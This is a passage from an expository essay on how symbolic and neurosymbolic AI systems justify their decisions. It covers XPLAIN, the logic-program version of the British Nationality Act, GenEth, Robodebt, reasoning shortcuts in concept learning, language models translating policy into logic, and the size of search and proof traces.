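William Swartout's solution was to have a program write the expert system and record how it did so. His test case was an existing program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The right dose is close to a poisonous one, and patients vary in how sensitive they are to it.

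The existing program, the Digitalis Advisor, could describe its own code in English, but *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) shows that these descriptions told physicians little. When a patient had myxedema, a thyroid disease, the program reported that it had added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The list changes were bookkeeping, and nothing in the report gave a medical reason for lowering the dose. Medical staff who tried the program in 1979 asked for such reasons. One asked why it was recommending a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to answer in person that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

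XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The first, the domain model, describes how the heart and the drug work, without any advice about what to do. For this example, it contains four causal links:

- More digitalis increases automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker.
- A low level of potassium in the blood increases automaticity.
- A high level of calcium in the blood increases automaticity.
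- Increased automaticity can cause ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening disturbance of the heartbeat.

The second body of knowledge is a set of domain principles, which are general methods for getting something done. The relevant principle has three parts, none of which mentions digitalis or potassium. Its goal is to anticipate a drug's toxic effects. Its "domain rationale" is a pattern to look for in the domain model: a finding that causes a danger that more of the drug would also cause. Its method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and otherwise leave it unchanged.

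An automatic programmer then combines the two:

1. It begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
2. It finds the principle whose goal matches, and fills in "digitalis" as the drug.
3. It searches the domain model for the pattern. Low potassium fits, because it raises automaticity and so does digitalis. High calcium fits for the same reason.
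4. It writes one piece of code for each match. If potassium is low, reduce the dose. If calcium is high, reduce the dose.
5. It decides what should happen when a patient has both. It checks in the domain model that neither finding causes the other, since otherwise it would be correcting twice for one problem, and that their effects add up. Both checks succeed, so it arranges the reductions one after the other.
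6. It requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a number below 1. Repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose.

The programmer continues until every goal has become a basic operation such as multiplying two numbers. It saves the whole tree of goals, with the principle it used at each point and the part of the domain model that the principle matched. XPLAIN uses this record to answer questions.

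If the physician types "why?" when the finished program requests the patient's potassium level, the program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. It explains that low potassium and more digitalis both increase automaticity, which may lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it reduces the dose if potassium is low. If the physician asks the same about calcium, the program gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

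This is the most literal attempt to trace a rule to first principles, meaning the domain knowledge that supports it. The code came from the domain model and the principles, so the justification describes how the rule actually came about, which is an advantage over a justification written afterwards and attached to the rule. If a developer changes the model and reruns the programmer, the code and its justification change together.

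### What the derivation cost and what it left out

Writing the domain model and the principles was most of the work. Swartout had first planned to write the program's development record by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He found that once the knowledge was explicit enough to support real explanations, generating the code from it took little more effort. Recording the reasons is still far more work than writing a rule such as "if potassium is low, reduce the dose".

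The extra work exposed an error in the old program, which treated myxedema as something that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, as low potassium does. When the developers tried to fit myxedema into the domain model, its effect did not combine with the others in the way the principle required. They went back to the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug builds up. Its effect belonged in the part of the program that calculates excretion. The old trace for a patient with myxedema could have been faithful and complete without revealing the error, because the fault was in the reason for the rule.

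XPLAIN's justifications explain the direction of a change better than its size. In one example the calcium level is 13, above the threshold of 11, so the program multiplies the dose by a constant of 0.8, reducing it from 0.25 to 0.20. The old program used a threshold of 10 and a constant of 0.75. The causal links explain why the dose should fall in both versions, but not why either threshold or constant was chosen. Swartout notes that the developer supplied the numerical constants XPLAIN needed, so a trace to principles still contained numbers entered by hand.

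Other questions were also beyond it:

- It could not explain the checks in step 5, although whether two effects add up is a medical matter that a physician might well dispute.
- It could not clear up a misunderstanding about a term. One user did not know whether "stable" kidney function could include function that was stable but abnormal.
- It could not indicate how much a recommendation mattered. If it advised a dose at two in the morning, it could not add that a few hours either way would make little difference.

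Asking "why?" again did not always produce a deeper reason, either. In another example, the program requests information about a particular heart rhythm, and its first answer to "why?" is that digitalis can cause that rhythm, which is a highly specific sign of poisoning. Its second answer is only that checking for highly specific signs is one step in assessing toxicity. The principle behind that step has no domain rationale, so the program can name the larger task but give no further reason.

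XPLAIN also reproduced only major portions of the old program. Swartout had not yet done the part that assesses whether the drug is helping or the part that models excretion, though he expected no conceptual obstacles.

### The Explainable Expert Systems project

A later project at the University of Southern California, also involving Swartout, added definitions and a form of conversation. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* illustrates both with a program that suggests improvements to code in the programming language Lisp. The program recommends replacing the command `setq` with `setf`. When the user asks why, the program answers that this makes the code easier to maintain, and the user asks why again.

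The new program treated the second "why?" as a question about what it had just said, as most people would, whereas MYCIN would have treated it as a question about the larger goal. The program answered that a change improves maintainability, by definition, if the new command has a more general use than the old one. `setf` can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while `setq` works only for simple variables. The user could then ask what a generalized variable is, and if the definition didn't help, the program gave examples.

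To do this, the program had to record reformulations, a kind of step that XPLAIN did not record. When it had no method for a goal, it used its definitions to restate the goal in other terms. "Apply changes that improve maintainability" became "apply changes whose new command is more general", which became a list of particular changes. Because the program saved each restatement, it could later explain how a vague aim became specific advice.

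The chain ends in a definition that a programmer may well reject. Paris concedes that some readers will not agree that `setf` makes a program easier to maintain, but argues that seeing the reason is especially useful in that case. A user who disagrees can see that the dispute is about whether more general commands are easier to maintain, rather than about `setq` itself.

The project built only demonstration-size systems: the Lisp adviser and two prototypes, one for diagnosing faults in computer networks and one for assisting cardiologists in intensive care. Paris calls capturing a system's complete design rationale a daunting task, and the project recorded only the parts that its explanations needed. The method worked on this small scale, but that doesn't show that a lender could afford to use it for several thousand rules.

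### Where the reasons stop

Lenat and Marcus, whose list of requirements for trustworthy AI begins with explanation, want repeated questioning to end at first principles and given truths. The tetracycline chain suggests how hard it is to say where that end is. Clancey notes that each of its steps could be expanded, for example by asking how chelation occurs, under what conditions, and which molecules take part. The expansion soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, and he sees no limit to the detail one could add.

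In practice, somebody chooses where an explanation stops. Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype in which the stopping point can be adjusted. It contains a causal chain from an overactive parathyroid gland to kidney stones, with a complexity score for each concept. A user with little expertise gets two steps: the gland raises calcium in the blood, and high calcium causes stones. On request, the program adds that the gland does this by breaking down bone, and that the extra calcium reaches the urine. An expert who asks how the gland breaks down bone gets an answer about a signalling molecule and a type of bone cell. Wallis and Shortliffe write that builders always have to limit the detail, either because nobody knows more or because more would not be useful. They attach a short written note where the chain ends.

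Clancey considers an explanation satisfying when it connects to something the listener already accepts, such as that people don't want black teeth. But a chain of reasons can satisfy its reader and still end in a mistake. Medical students used to learn that a low glucose level in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because the bacteria eat the glucose. Research has discredited this explanation, although it is still a good way to remember the rule.

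Justifications outside computing also lack a natural end point, and they are still useful. A physician deciding whether to break the tetracycline rule needs to know about the drug's effect on teeth, but knowing about the chemical bonds involved would not change the decision. The regress does mean that there is no single complete trace to first principles that a system either contains or lacks. Anyone who advertises such a trace should be able to say where it stops and who chose that stopping point.

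By 1993 Clancey had changed his mind about what a justification is. The MYCIN project had thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In the abstract of his later article, Clancey calls such descriptions "post-hoc design rationales". He says they help people to understand why somebody wrote a rule, and to improve it, but don't prove that the rule is right. He adds that people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. He thinks a useful rationale describes what went wrong when people used the previous version.

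XPLAIN partly escapes this criticism, since its record existed before the code did. But Swartout's team wrote the domain model and the principles to recreate an existing adviser. The record accurately shows how XPLAIN arrived at "reduce the dose if potassium is low", but not what the original program's developers had in mind. It also does not show that the causal links are correct, since they were taken as given, just as MYCIN's rules were.

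Clancey's later view suggests that the lender could keep a modest record beside rule 1 of who set the 12-month threshold, when, on what data, and what had gone wrong under the previous threshold. This would take fairly little work. It would also be more useful to an applicant or an auditor than a derivation of the number 12 from the economics of employment, and such a derivation probably doesn't exist.

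### A statute as the end of the trace

For some rules, the reason is that a legislature enacted them. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Marek Sergot, Fariba Sadri and colleagues translated much of a 1981 statute on citizenship into rules of the kind Prolog uses. Section 1(1) of the Act becomes, roughly:

- A person is a British citizen under section 1(1) if the person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, and a parent was at that time a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

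Each rule is labelled with the number of the section it translates. For a child born in London in 1984 to a mother who was settled there, the trace starts from the date, the place and the mother's status and ends at citizenship under section 1(1). This stopping point is much less arbitrary than the one in the tetracycline chain, because section 1(1) makes the child a citizen. An official or a judge would normally stop there too. The trace is reliable only if the rules translate the law accurately, but a lawyer can check this by comparing each rule with its section.

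Parts of the Act are harder to handle this way. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as meeting the conditions of section 1(1) "unless the contrary is shown". A program can apply this by checking whether its records contain anything to the contrary, but it must be able to withdraw the conclusion if the parents turn up. An applicant for naturalisation must be of good character, and the minister may then grant citizenship "if he thinks fit". The program can take the minister's decision as a fact, but the trace then ends at that decision and doesn't include the reasons for it.

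A section of a statute also differs from the norm the statute is meant to serve. Under the Act as originally passed, a man counted as a child's father only if the child was legitimate. A child born in London to an unmarried British father and a mother who was neither British nor settled was therefore not a citizen under section 1(1). A trace of that result would have been correct, with legal authority for every step. Parliament later changed the law for children born from July 2006. The case for changing it concerned fairness between children, which no trace through the Act could have contained.

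### A principle learned from judged cases

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have tried to put the ethical norm itself into the program. *GenEth: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer* (2014) describes their system, GenEth, which learns a principle from cases in which ethicists agree on the right action. It grew out of earlier work on a medical dilemma in which a patient refuses a treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

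The Andersons describe each action by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties. For this dilemma, the duties are to avoid harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Trying again is a mild violation of autonomy and scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the patient's decision is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not, for example because fear is affecting it. The system then works with the difference between the two actions:

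$$\Delta_{\text{autonomy}} = -1 - 2 = -3 \quad\text{(fully autonomous)} \qquad \Delta_{\text{autonomy}} = -1 - 1 = -2 \quad\text{(not fully)}$$

It does the same for harm and benefit. A learning program then searches for conditions on these differences that fit every case the ethicists have judged. It found the principle that the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or lose the patient a great deal of benefit. Challenging the refusal is right only if the loss of autonomy is no worse than −2 and the gain on one of the other duties is large enough. If someone refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of a long-held religious belief, the difference in autonomy is −3, so the worker should accept the decision.

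The principle is explicit, so a person can read it and object to it. A trace that uses it can also cite the judged cases that led to it, which most statements of ethical principle can't do. But the trace ends at the ethicists' verdicts, and the system has no record of why they reached them. People also supply the scores, so they make much of the moral judgement before the system starts reasoning. For example, deciding that a frightened patient's refusal is "not fully autonomous" nearly settles the case.

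The Andersons tested GenEth by giving five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, 28 questions about dilemmas in several areas. The ethicists' answers matched the system's about 88% of the time. This suggests that the learned principles extend reasonably well to new cases of the same sort. But the test measures agreement with a small panel, so a principle that reproduced a mistake the panel shared would score just as well.

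### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly a simple rule can go wrong when nobody traces it to its legal basis. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It compared the income people had declared each fortnight with annual figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

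A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose someone earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and received benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. They declared everything correctly. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above 100 dollars a fortnight. The scheme would calculate:

$$\frac{13 \times 1000}{26} = 500 \qquad 0.5 \times (500 - 100) = 200 \qquad 13 \times 200 = 2600$$

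The person receives a demand for 2,600 dollars but owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose income was steady, and many people on benefits have irregular work.

This calculation would pass every check on a trace discussed so far. It is short and complete, anyone with the file can repeat it by hand, and each number affects the result. The faulty step treats an average as actual income. This was often factually wrong, and it had no legal basis because the legislation generally made entitlement depend on what a person received in each fortnight.

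The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation, but the proposal that went to ministers in 2015 did not mention that the law would need to change. In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement with victims found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

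The convention that Sergot and colleagues used for the Nationality Act would require each rule in such a system to name the section that authorises it. No section authorised the averaging rule. An official could still have cited the wrong section, but a lawyer or a welfare recipient could then have checked the citation.

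## Checking that the symbols mean what their names say

The lender's program decides whether a rule applies by checking whether one string of characters matches another. It would make the same decisions if "stable income" were replaced everywhere with "xq7", because only the reader uses the phrase's English meaning. A trace can therefore be faithful and complete, and its rules well justified, even if its symbols don't stand for what the reader thinks they do.

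### Names that do no work

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about giving parts of a program names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". According to the passage quoted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggests calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding.

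He had the same complaint about stored facts. Some programs represented the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. The essay *Truly Part of You* quotes his test, which is to rename STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The link then records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073, which "looks much more dubious". Lenat and Marcus's deduction that a proud parent is smiling would also work the same way if someone renamed every term in it.

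John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned this into a general argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022). His example is a small causal graph in which the season affects how often it rains and how often the sprinkler runs, either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The graph looks easy to understand, but the same mathematics could describe someone's sleep, with the season affecting room temperature and exercise, both affecting sleep quality, and sleep affecting the next day's work. Replacing the labels with random strings leaves the graph's content unchanged but makes it look much harder to interpret.

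Wentworth grants that causal models are useful for problems other than connecting their labels to the world. But he thinks people are looking for this connection when they try to interpret a neural network, for instance by searching for a neuron that responds to trees. Somebody interpreting a node that a programmer has labelled "tree" also has to ignore the label and find out what the node represents. He sees no reason to think this is easier than interpreting a neuron, where it is at least obvious that we don't know what it represents.

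The argument still influences discussions of AI safety. In *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a 2025 forum thread, one reply consists only of a link to Wentworth's post. Another participant agrees that nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning.

One reader of Wentworth's post agreed with its main point but thought the title went too far, because symbolic models may need far fewer parts. A model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to interpret than one with 5,000, but a model with a trillion is not clearly easier than one with a quadrillion. A second reader doubted that symbolic models would usually be much smaller, expecting this only when the data are too noisy to support anything but a simple model, or when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as a lender does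 when it writes its own rules.

### Renaming the loan symbols

Structure is informative too, even without labels. After renaming, the lender's rules are:

- Rule 1: if G1 is at least 12, then G4.
- Rule 2: if G2, then G4.
- Rule 3: if G4 and G3 is below 0.40, then G5.
- Rule 4: if no rule gives G5, then G6.

For the refused applicant, G1 is 9, G2 is false and G3 is 0.35, and the program concludes G6. A reader can see that both routes to G4 failed, and can work out that a G1 of 12 would have led to G5 and that lowering G3 would have changed nothing. So the reader still has both the sufficient reason and the contrastive explanations.

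Without meaningful names, the rules no longer show what the decision is about. The same rules could come from a greenhouse system, where a seedling counts as hardy if it is at least 12 weeks old or grafted, and the gardener plants it out if it is hardy and the soil moisture is below 0.40. A person would need to know which of the two systems G6 came from before they could object to it as unfair.

An auditor can recover most of the lost meaning, because the lender's inputs and outputs have fixed connections to the world. The value of G1 comes from a box on the application form, which a clerk checks against a contract. G6 makes the program send a refusal letter. The auditor can submit applications with known facts and see which symbols change. I think the best reply to Wentworth is that designers can fix the meaning of a symbol by choosing the procedure that sets it, and anyone can then test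 that procedure. Researchers can also test a neuron with known inputs, but nobody chose in advance what it should respond to.

G4, formerly "stable income", has no such connection. If the lender deleted it and used the rule "approve if the debt ratio is below 0.40 and the applicant has 12 months in the job or a pension", every decision would stay the same. Yet an applicant with 14 months in a job that ends next Friday counts as having a "stable income". Only data on whether past applicants with G4 kept their incomes could show that the name is accurate.

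An input can have a misleading name too. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a trace that called the averaged figure "fortnightly income" would have hidden the faulty averaging.

### Right decisions from the wrong concepts

Checking what a symbol means is harder when a neural network assigns it. Many neurosymbolic systems use a network to turn an image into symbols, such as "red light", and then apply rules to them. The network has to learn what counts as a red light, because nobody gives it a definition. The problem of connecting symbols to the right things in the world is called symbol grounding.

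*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses a way this learning goes wrong, called a reasoning shortcut. The system gives right answers using correct rules, but its symbols stand for the wrong things.

Their best-known example is a car that must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road. Developers usually train such a system on decisions alone, because labelling every concept in every image is expensive. Each training image is labelled only "stop" or "go", so the network has to learn what counts as a red light from those labels.

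Suppose an image shows a red light and no pedestrian, and the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability of stopping is

$$1 - (1 - 0.9)(1 - 0.2) = 0.92$$

A network that swaps the two concepts would give 0.2 for "red light" and 0.9 for "pedestrian". The probability of stopping would still be 0.92. Training rewards both networks equally, so it does not favour the one with the right concepts.

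The table shows a network that has completely swapped the two concepts. The last two columns use a different rule, for an emergency vehicle that may cross red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

| What is on the road | What the network reports | Decision under the ordinary rule | Decision under the emergency rule | Correct emergency decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go |
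| Red light only | Pedestrian only | stop | stop | go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | stop | go | stop |
| Both | Both | stop | stop | stop |

Under the ordinary rule, the car acts correctly in all four situations, but in two of them its trace gives the wrong reason. A passenger who asked why the car had stopped for a pedestrian would read that the light was red. Under the emergency rule, the car acts wrongly in two situations, and in one of these it drives at a pedestrian.

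Another shortcut besides swapping is for a network to report "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never to report "pedestrian". This network would also be right in all four situations under the ordinary rule. Under the emergency rule it would never stop, so it would be wrong in both situations with a pedestrian.

A formal proof would not reveal the problem. Engineers could prove that the emergency vehicle always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, and the proof would also be valid for the swapped network, where that symbol stands for red lights. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) note more generally that such guarantees cover what the user wanted only if the formal specification captures it and the system respects the symbols' intended meaning. They add that an explanation can be faithful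 to the symbolic computation without explaining how the network produced its symbols.

The loan system could develop the same fault if a network read the applicants' documents. Since 12 months in a job and a pension both make income "stable", the network could swap the two symbols without changing any decision. A pensioner would then read that they had been approved because of their job. If the lender later stopped accepting pensions, the program would start refusing people who had been in a job for 12 months.

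### When shortcuts arise

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, bring together the theory that researchers have developed since. Let $g$ be the true concepts in a situation, such as "red light, no pedestrian", and let $\beta$ be the rules that turn concepts into a decision. Let $\alpha$ describe the network, so that $\alpha(g)$ is what it reports when the truth is $g$. The network's decisions are right on all the training data if

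$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every situation } g \text{ in the training data}$$

Reporting the truth always satisfies this condition, and any other $\alpha$ that satisfies it is a shortcut. In the driving example, three of the four situations lead to "stop". When one of them occurs, the network can report any of the three without changing the decision. Only one situation leads to "go", so it must be reported correctly. That gives $3^3 \times 1 = 27$ mappings that satisfy the condition, of which 26 are shortcuts.

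The count assumes that each image has definite true concepts, that each set of concepts leads to one decision, and that the network treats a given situation the same way every time. For the usual systems based on probabilistic logic, if there are no such shortcuts, a network that fits the decisions perfectly must have learned the right concepts.

The count depends on four things, the first of which is the rules. Suppose two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$ are each 0 or 1, and the training label is $2C_1 + C_2$. The four combinations give four different labels, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is instead "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three combinations share a label, as in the driving example, and even unlimited training data would not separate them.

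The second is which situations the training data include. In a standard test, a system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns to give their sum. Suppose its only training examples are a 4 and a 5 with the answer 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the answer 5. It could get both sums right while reading the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4. Ten ordered pairs of digits sum to 9 and six sum to 5, so 60 ways of reading the four digits fit the data. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leave only the correct reading.

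The third is the design of the network. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads both bits together has 15 shortcuts. If it must read each bit separately and in the same way, it has only one, which is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

The last factor is what the training rewards. If the system must also be able to redraw each image from its symbols, it cannot give two different digits the same name, but it can still swap their names. Without some extra requirement, even absurd solutions can fit the training feedback. Marra and colleagues describe a task in which the only feedback is that the first two digits must sum to the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every digit as 0.

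*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, "red light or pedestrian" means the same as "pedestrian or red light". *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) investigates when symmetries account for the alternative solutions. Exchanging the two concepts is a symmetry of the driving rule, but merging them into one is not, so a designer who looked only for symmetries would miss some of the 26.

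### Testing decisions and concepts separately

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, present rsbench, a set of tasks for measuring the damage done by reasoning shortcuts. They trained several kinds of system and scored each system's decisions and concepts separately. The table shows F1 scores for two neurosymbolic systems. DeepProbLog combines a neural network with a probabilistic form of Prolog, and Logic Tensor Networks use a logic in which statements can be partly true. An F1 score reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

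| Task | System | Decisions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits, both even or both odd | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Compare patterns of coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Choose driving actions in simulated scenes | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 |

In the digit task, DeepProbLog nearly always gave the right sum but almost never read the digits correctly. It used only about half of the ten digits. A trace from such a system might explain the sum of a 2 and a 6 as "3 + 5 = 8", where the arithmetic is correct but both digits are misread.

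For the driving task, the researchers also tried the emergency rule without retraining the networks. The decision score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks.

The researchers chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the results don't show how common the problem is in systems that people use. Marconato and colleagues say its frequency in real applications is hard to gauge. But the results rule out using accurate decisions as evidence for accurate concepts.

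An evaluator can start checking a system before it is trained. The rsbench software includes a program that counts the mappings that fit a task, and Marconato and colleagues describe a newer procedure, based on answer set programming, that checks whether the rules allow any shortcut. After training, the most direct test is to label the concepts in a sample of images by hand and compare the labels with the network's output. The sample must include images where one concept is present and the other is absent. If the network has completely swapped pedestrians and red lights, for example, a dozen images with a pedestrian and no red light would reveal the swap, but images with both would not, however many there were.

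Developers who have no labelled images can train several networks on the same task and compare their concepts. If the networks differ on which images show a red light, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### How well the remedies work

Labelling the concepts during training is the most direct remedy. It is expensive, and in the worst case the labels have to cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn to identify the concepts correctly in the labelled combinations and still misidentify them in the rest.

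An approach that takes less work is to label only a few examples of each concept. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network places each image at a point in a space of learned features. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the network names a new image according to its nearest prototypes. The network is trained to satisfy the rules while taking account of each image's similarity to the labelled examples. With one labelled example for each concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on the digit task and from 25% to 94% on the coloured shapes.

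These are large gains for very little labelling. The guarantee behind these gains assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is more plausible for handwritten digits than for objects in a street. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also relies on one labelled image per digit to choose between interpretations that fit the answers equally well.

Another option is to give the network a second task that uses the same concepts. In the example with two sums, 60 readings of the digits fit the data. If the system must also say whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 remain. If it must instead give the product, four remain, because swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues write that only the correct reading remains in this case, which seems to be a slip. Requiring the sum, the comparison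 and the product together leaves only the correct reading.

Developers can also change how the system combines learning with logic. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode the rules and constraints in a single matrix that the system can use during training. They conclude that how a design couples the network to the rules is critical to reducing shortcuts.

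Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies for shortcuts. Researchers have tested four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, on a collection of dashcam images called BDD-OIA, and none of the four prevents every shortcut there. Andolfi and Giunchiglia still report significantly better concepts on BDD-OIA, so a remedy can be worth using even if it leaves some shortcuts in place.

When a developer can't remove the shortcuts, the system can still flag doubtful symbols. The bears method trains several networks, usually five to ten, and encourages them to learn different concepts while keeping their decisions accurate. One might classify pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts and high confidence for concepts on which they agree, such as green lights. This helps because ordinary neurosymbolic systems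 tend to be very confident even about concepts they have learned badly.

Renaming the symbols after training works only for some shortcuts. An engineer who discovers that the network has swapped two concepts can exchange their labels and get a correct trace, but relabelling can't separate concepts the network has merged, such as pedestrians and red lights.

A system that learns both its concepts and its rules can go wrong in more ways, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. Marconato and colleagues report that such a system does not always learn the right rules, even with labelled concepts.

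### When a language model writes the logic

A language model can replace the network that reads images. It translates a question or a policy into logical formulas, and a solver works out what follows from them. The solver's trace is faithful to its computation, but the translation may be wrong.

Suppose a lender's policy contains the sentence "No applicant gets a loan without 12 months in the job or a pension." Let $L$ mean that the applicant gets a loan, $E$ that they have 12 months in the job, and $P$ that they draw a pension. The first formula below is a correct translation, and the second has the implication backwards:

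$$L \Rightarrow (E \lor P) \qquad\qquad (E \lor P) \Rightarrow L$$

For an applicant with 14 months in the job and a debt ratio of 0.50, the solver can prove from the second formula that the applicant gets the loan, although the lender's rules disqualify the applicant. Every step of the proof is valid, so a proof checker would accept it, and the symbols have the right meanings. But one premise is wrong, even though it looks as if it came from the policy.

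A solver can't run a formula with a missing bracket or an undefined symbol, so it catches those translation errors. It can't detect a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Counting right answers can also miss such errors. For example, the backwards formula gives the right decision for an applicant with 14 months in the job and a debt ratio of 0.35. Marconato and colleagues describe a similar 2025 finding by Stein and others, who asked language models to produce both concepts and programs for solving a task. The models sometimes invented symbols with little connection to the input and still scored well.

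Regulations are harder to translate than one sentence of policy. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, discuss drug manufacturing, where the rules use specialised terms, leave conditions unstated and depend on context. They think language models can read such texts with reasonable accuracy, but they call it an open problem to translate them reliably into rules a machine can enforce. Their paper is a research agenda and gives no error rate.

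A lender could measure the error rate for its own documents. Someone who knows the policy would write correct formulas for a sample of sentences, and a solver would search for a case where the language model's version gives a different result. For the two formulas above, it would find an applicant who has 12 months in the job and gets no loan. This method compares the formulas' meanings, so it would not penalise a translation for being phrased differently.

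Rombach and colleagues propose that an explanation from a mixed system should mark which parts the system's structure guarantees and which are only a best effort. In their example, a manufacturer's software uses a language model to classify a fault as minor, major or critical. The software can guarantee that this step happened at the right point and that the answer was one of the three permitted words, but not that the classification was correct. The model can also generate reasons, but these may not describe how it reached its answer.

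For a lender that used a language model to read documents and a solver to decide, a marked explanation might look like this:

| Line of the explanation | What produced it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant has 9 months in the job and no pension | Language model, from scanned documents | Best effort |
| The policy requires 12 months in the job or a pension | Language model, from the policy | Best effort, until a person has checked the formula |
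| The applicant does not meet this requirement | Solver | Guaranteed, if the lines above are right |
| Decision: refuse | Solver | Guaranteed, if the lines above are right |

An applicant who wanted to contest the refusal would know to start with the first two lines.

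## When every step can be checked but the whole cannot be understood

The trace of the loan refusal has seven steps. A reader can check each one and keep the whole argument in mind. In a much larger system, a reader may be able to check any step and still never understand why the steps lead to the decision.

### A chess move with billions of reasons

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match, chose its moves by explicit rules. It generated the legal moves, the legal replies to each, and so on, and scored the positions at the end of these lines with a formula built from about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards. If $v(p)$ is the score of position $p$ for the player whose turn it is, and $p_m$ is the position after move $m$, then

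$$v(p) = \max_m\, -v(p_m)$$

The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

Deep Blue examined between 100 and 200 million positions a second, so it examined at least 18 billion in three minutes. An engineer could in principle log them all, but the log would be too long for anyone to read.

Much of a search turns out to be unnecessary, so one might hope to trim the log to something readable, as with the redundant tests in a decision tree. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore worked out in 1975 how much has to stay. Suppose every position has 35 legal moves and the program looks 12 moves ahead, six by each side. To show that its move is worth at least the score it gave, the program needs one good answer to everything the opponent might try, which takes $35^6$ lines of play. To show that no other move is worth more, it needs one good reply by the opponent to everything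 it might try itself, which takes another $35^6$. One line belongs to both sets, so the smallest complete justification has

$$2 \times 35^6 - 1 \approx 3.7 \text{ billion}$$

final positions.

Chess programs usually summarise a search by printing the line they calculate as best play for both sides. In this example, that is one line out of 3.7 billion. It doesn't show why the other moves are worse, even though most of the search went into establishing that.

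### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

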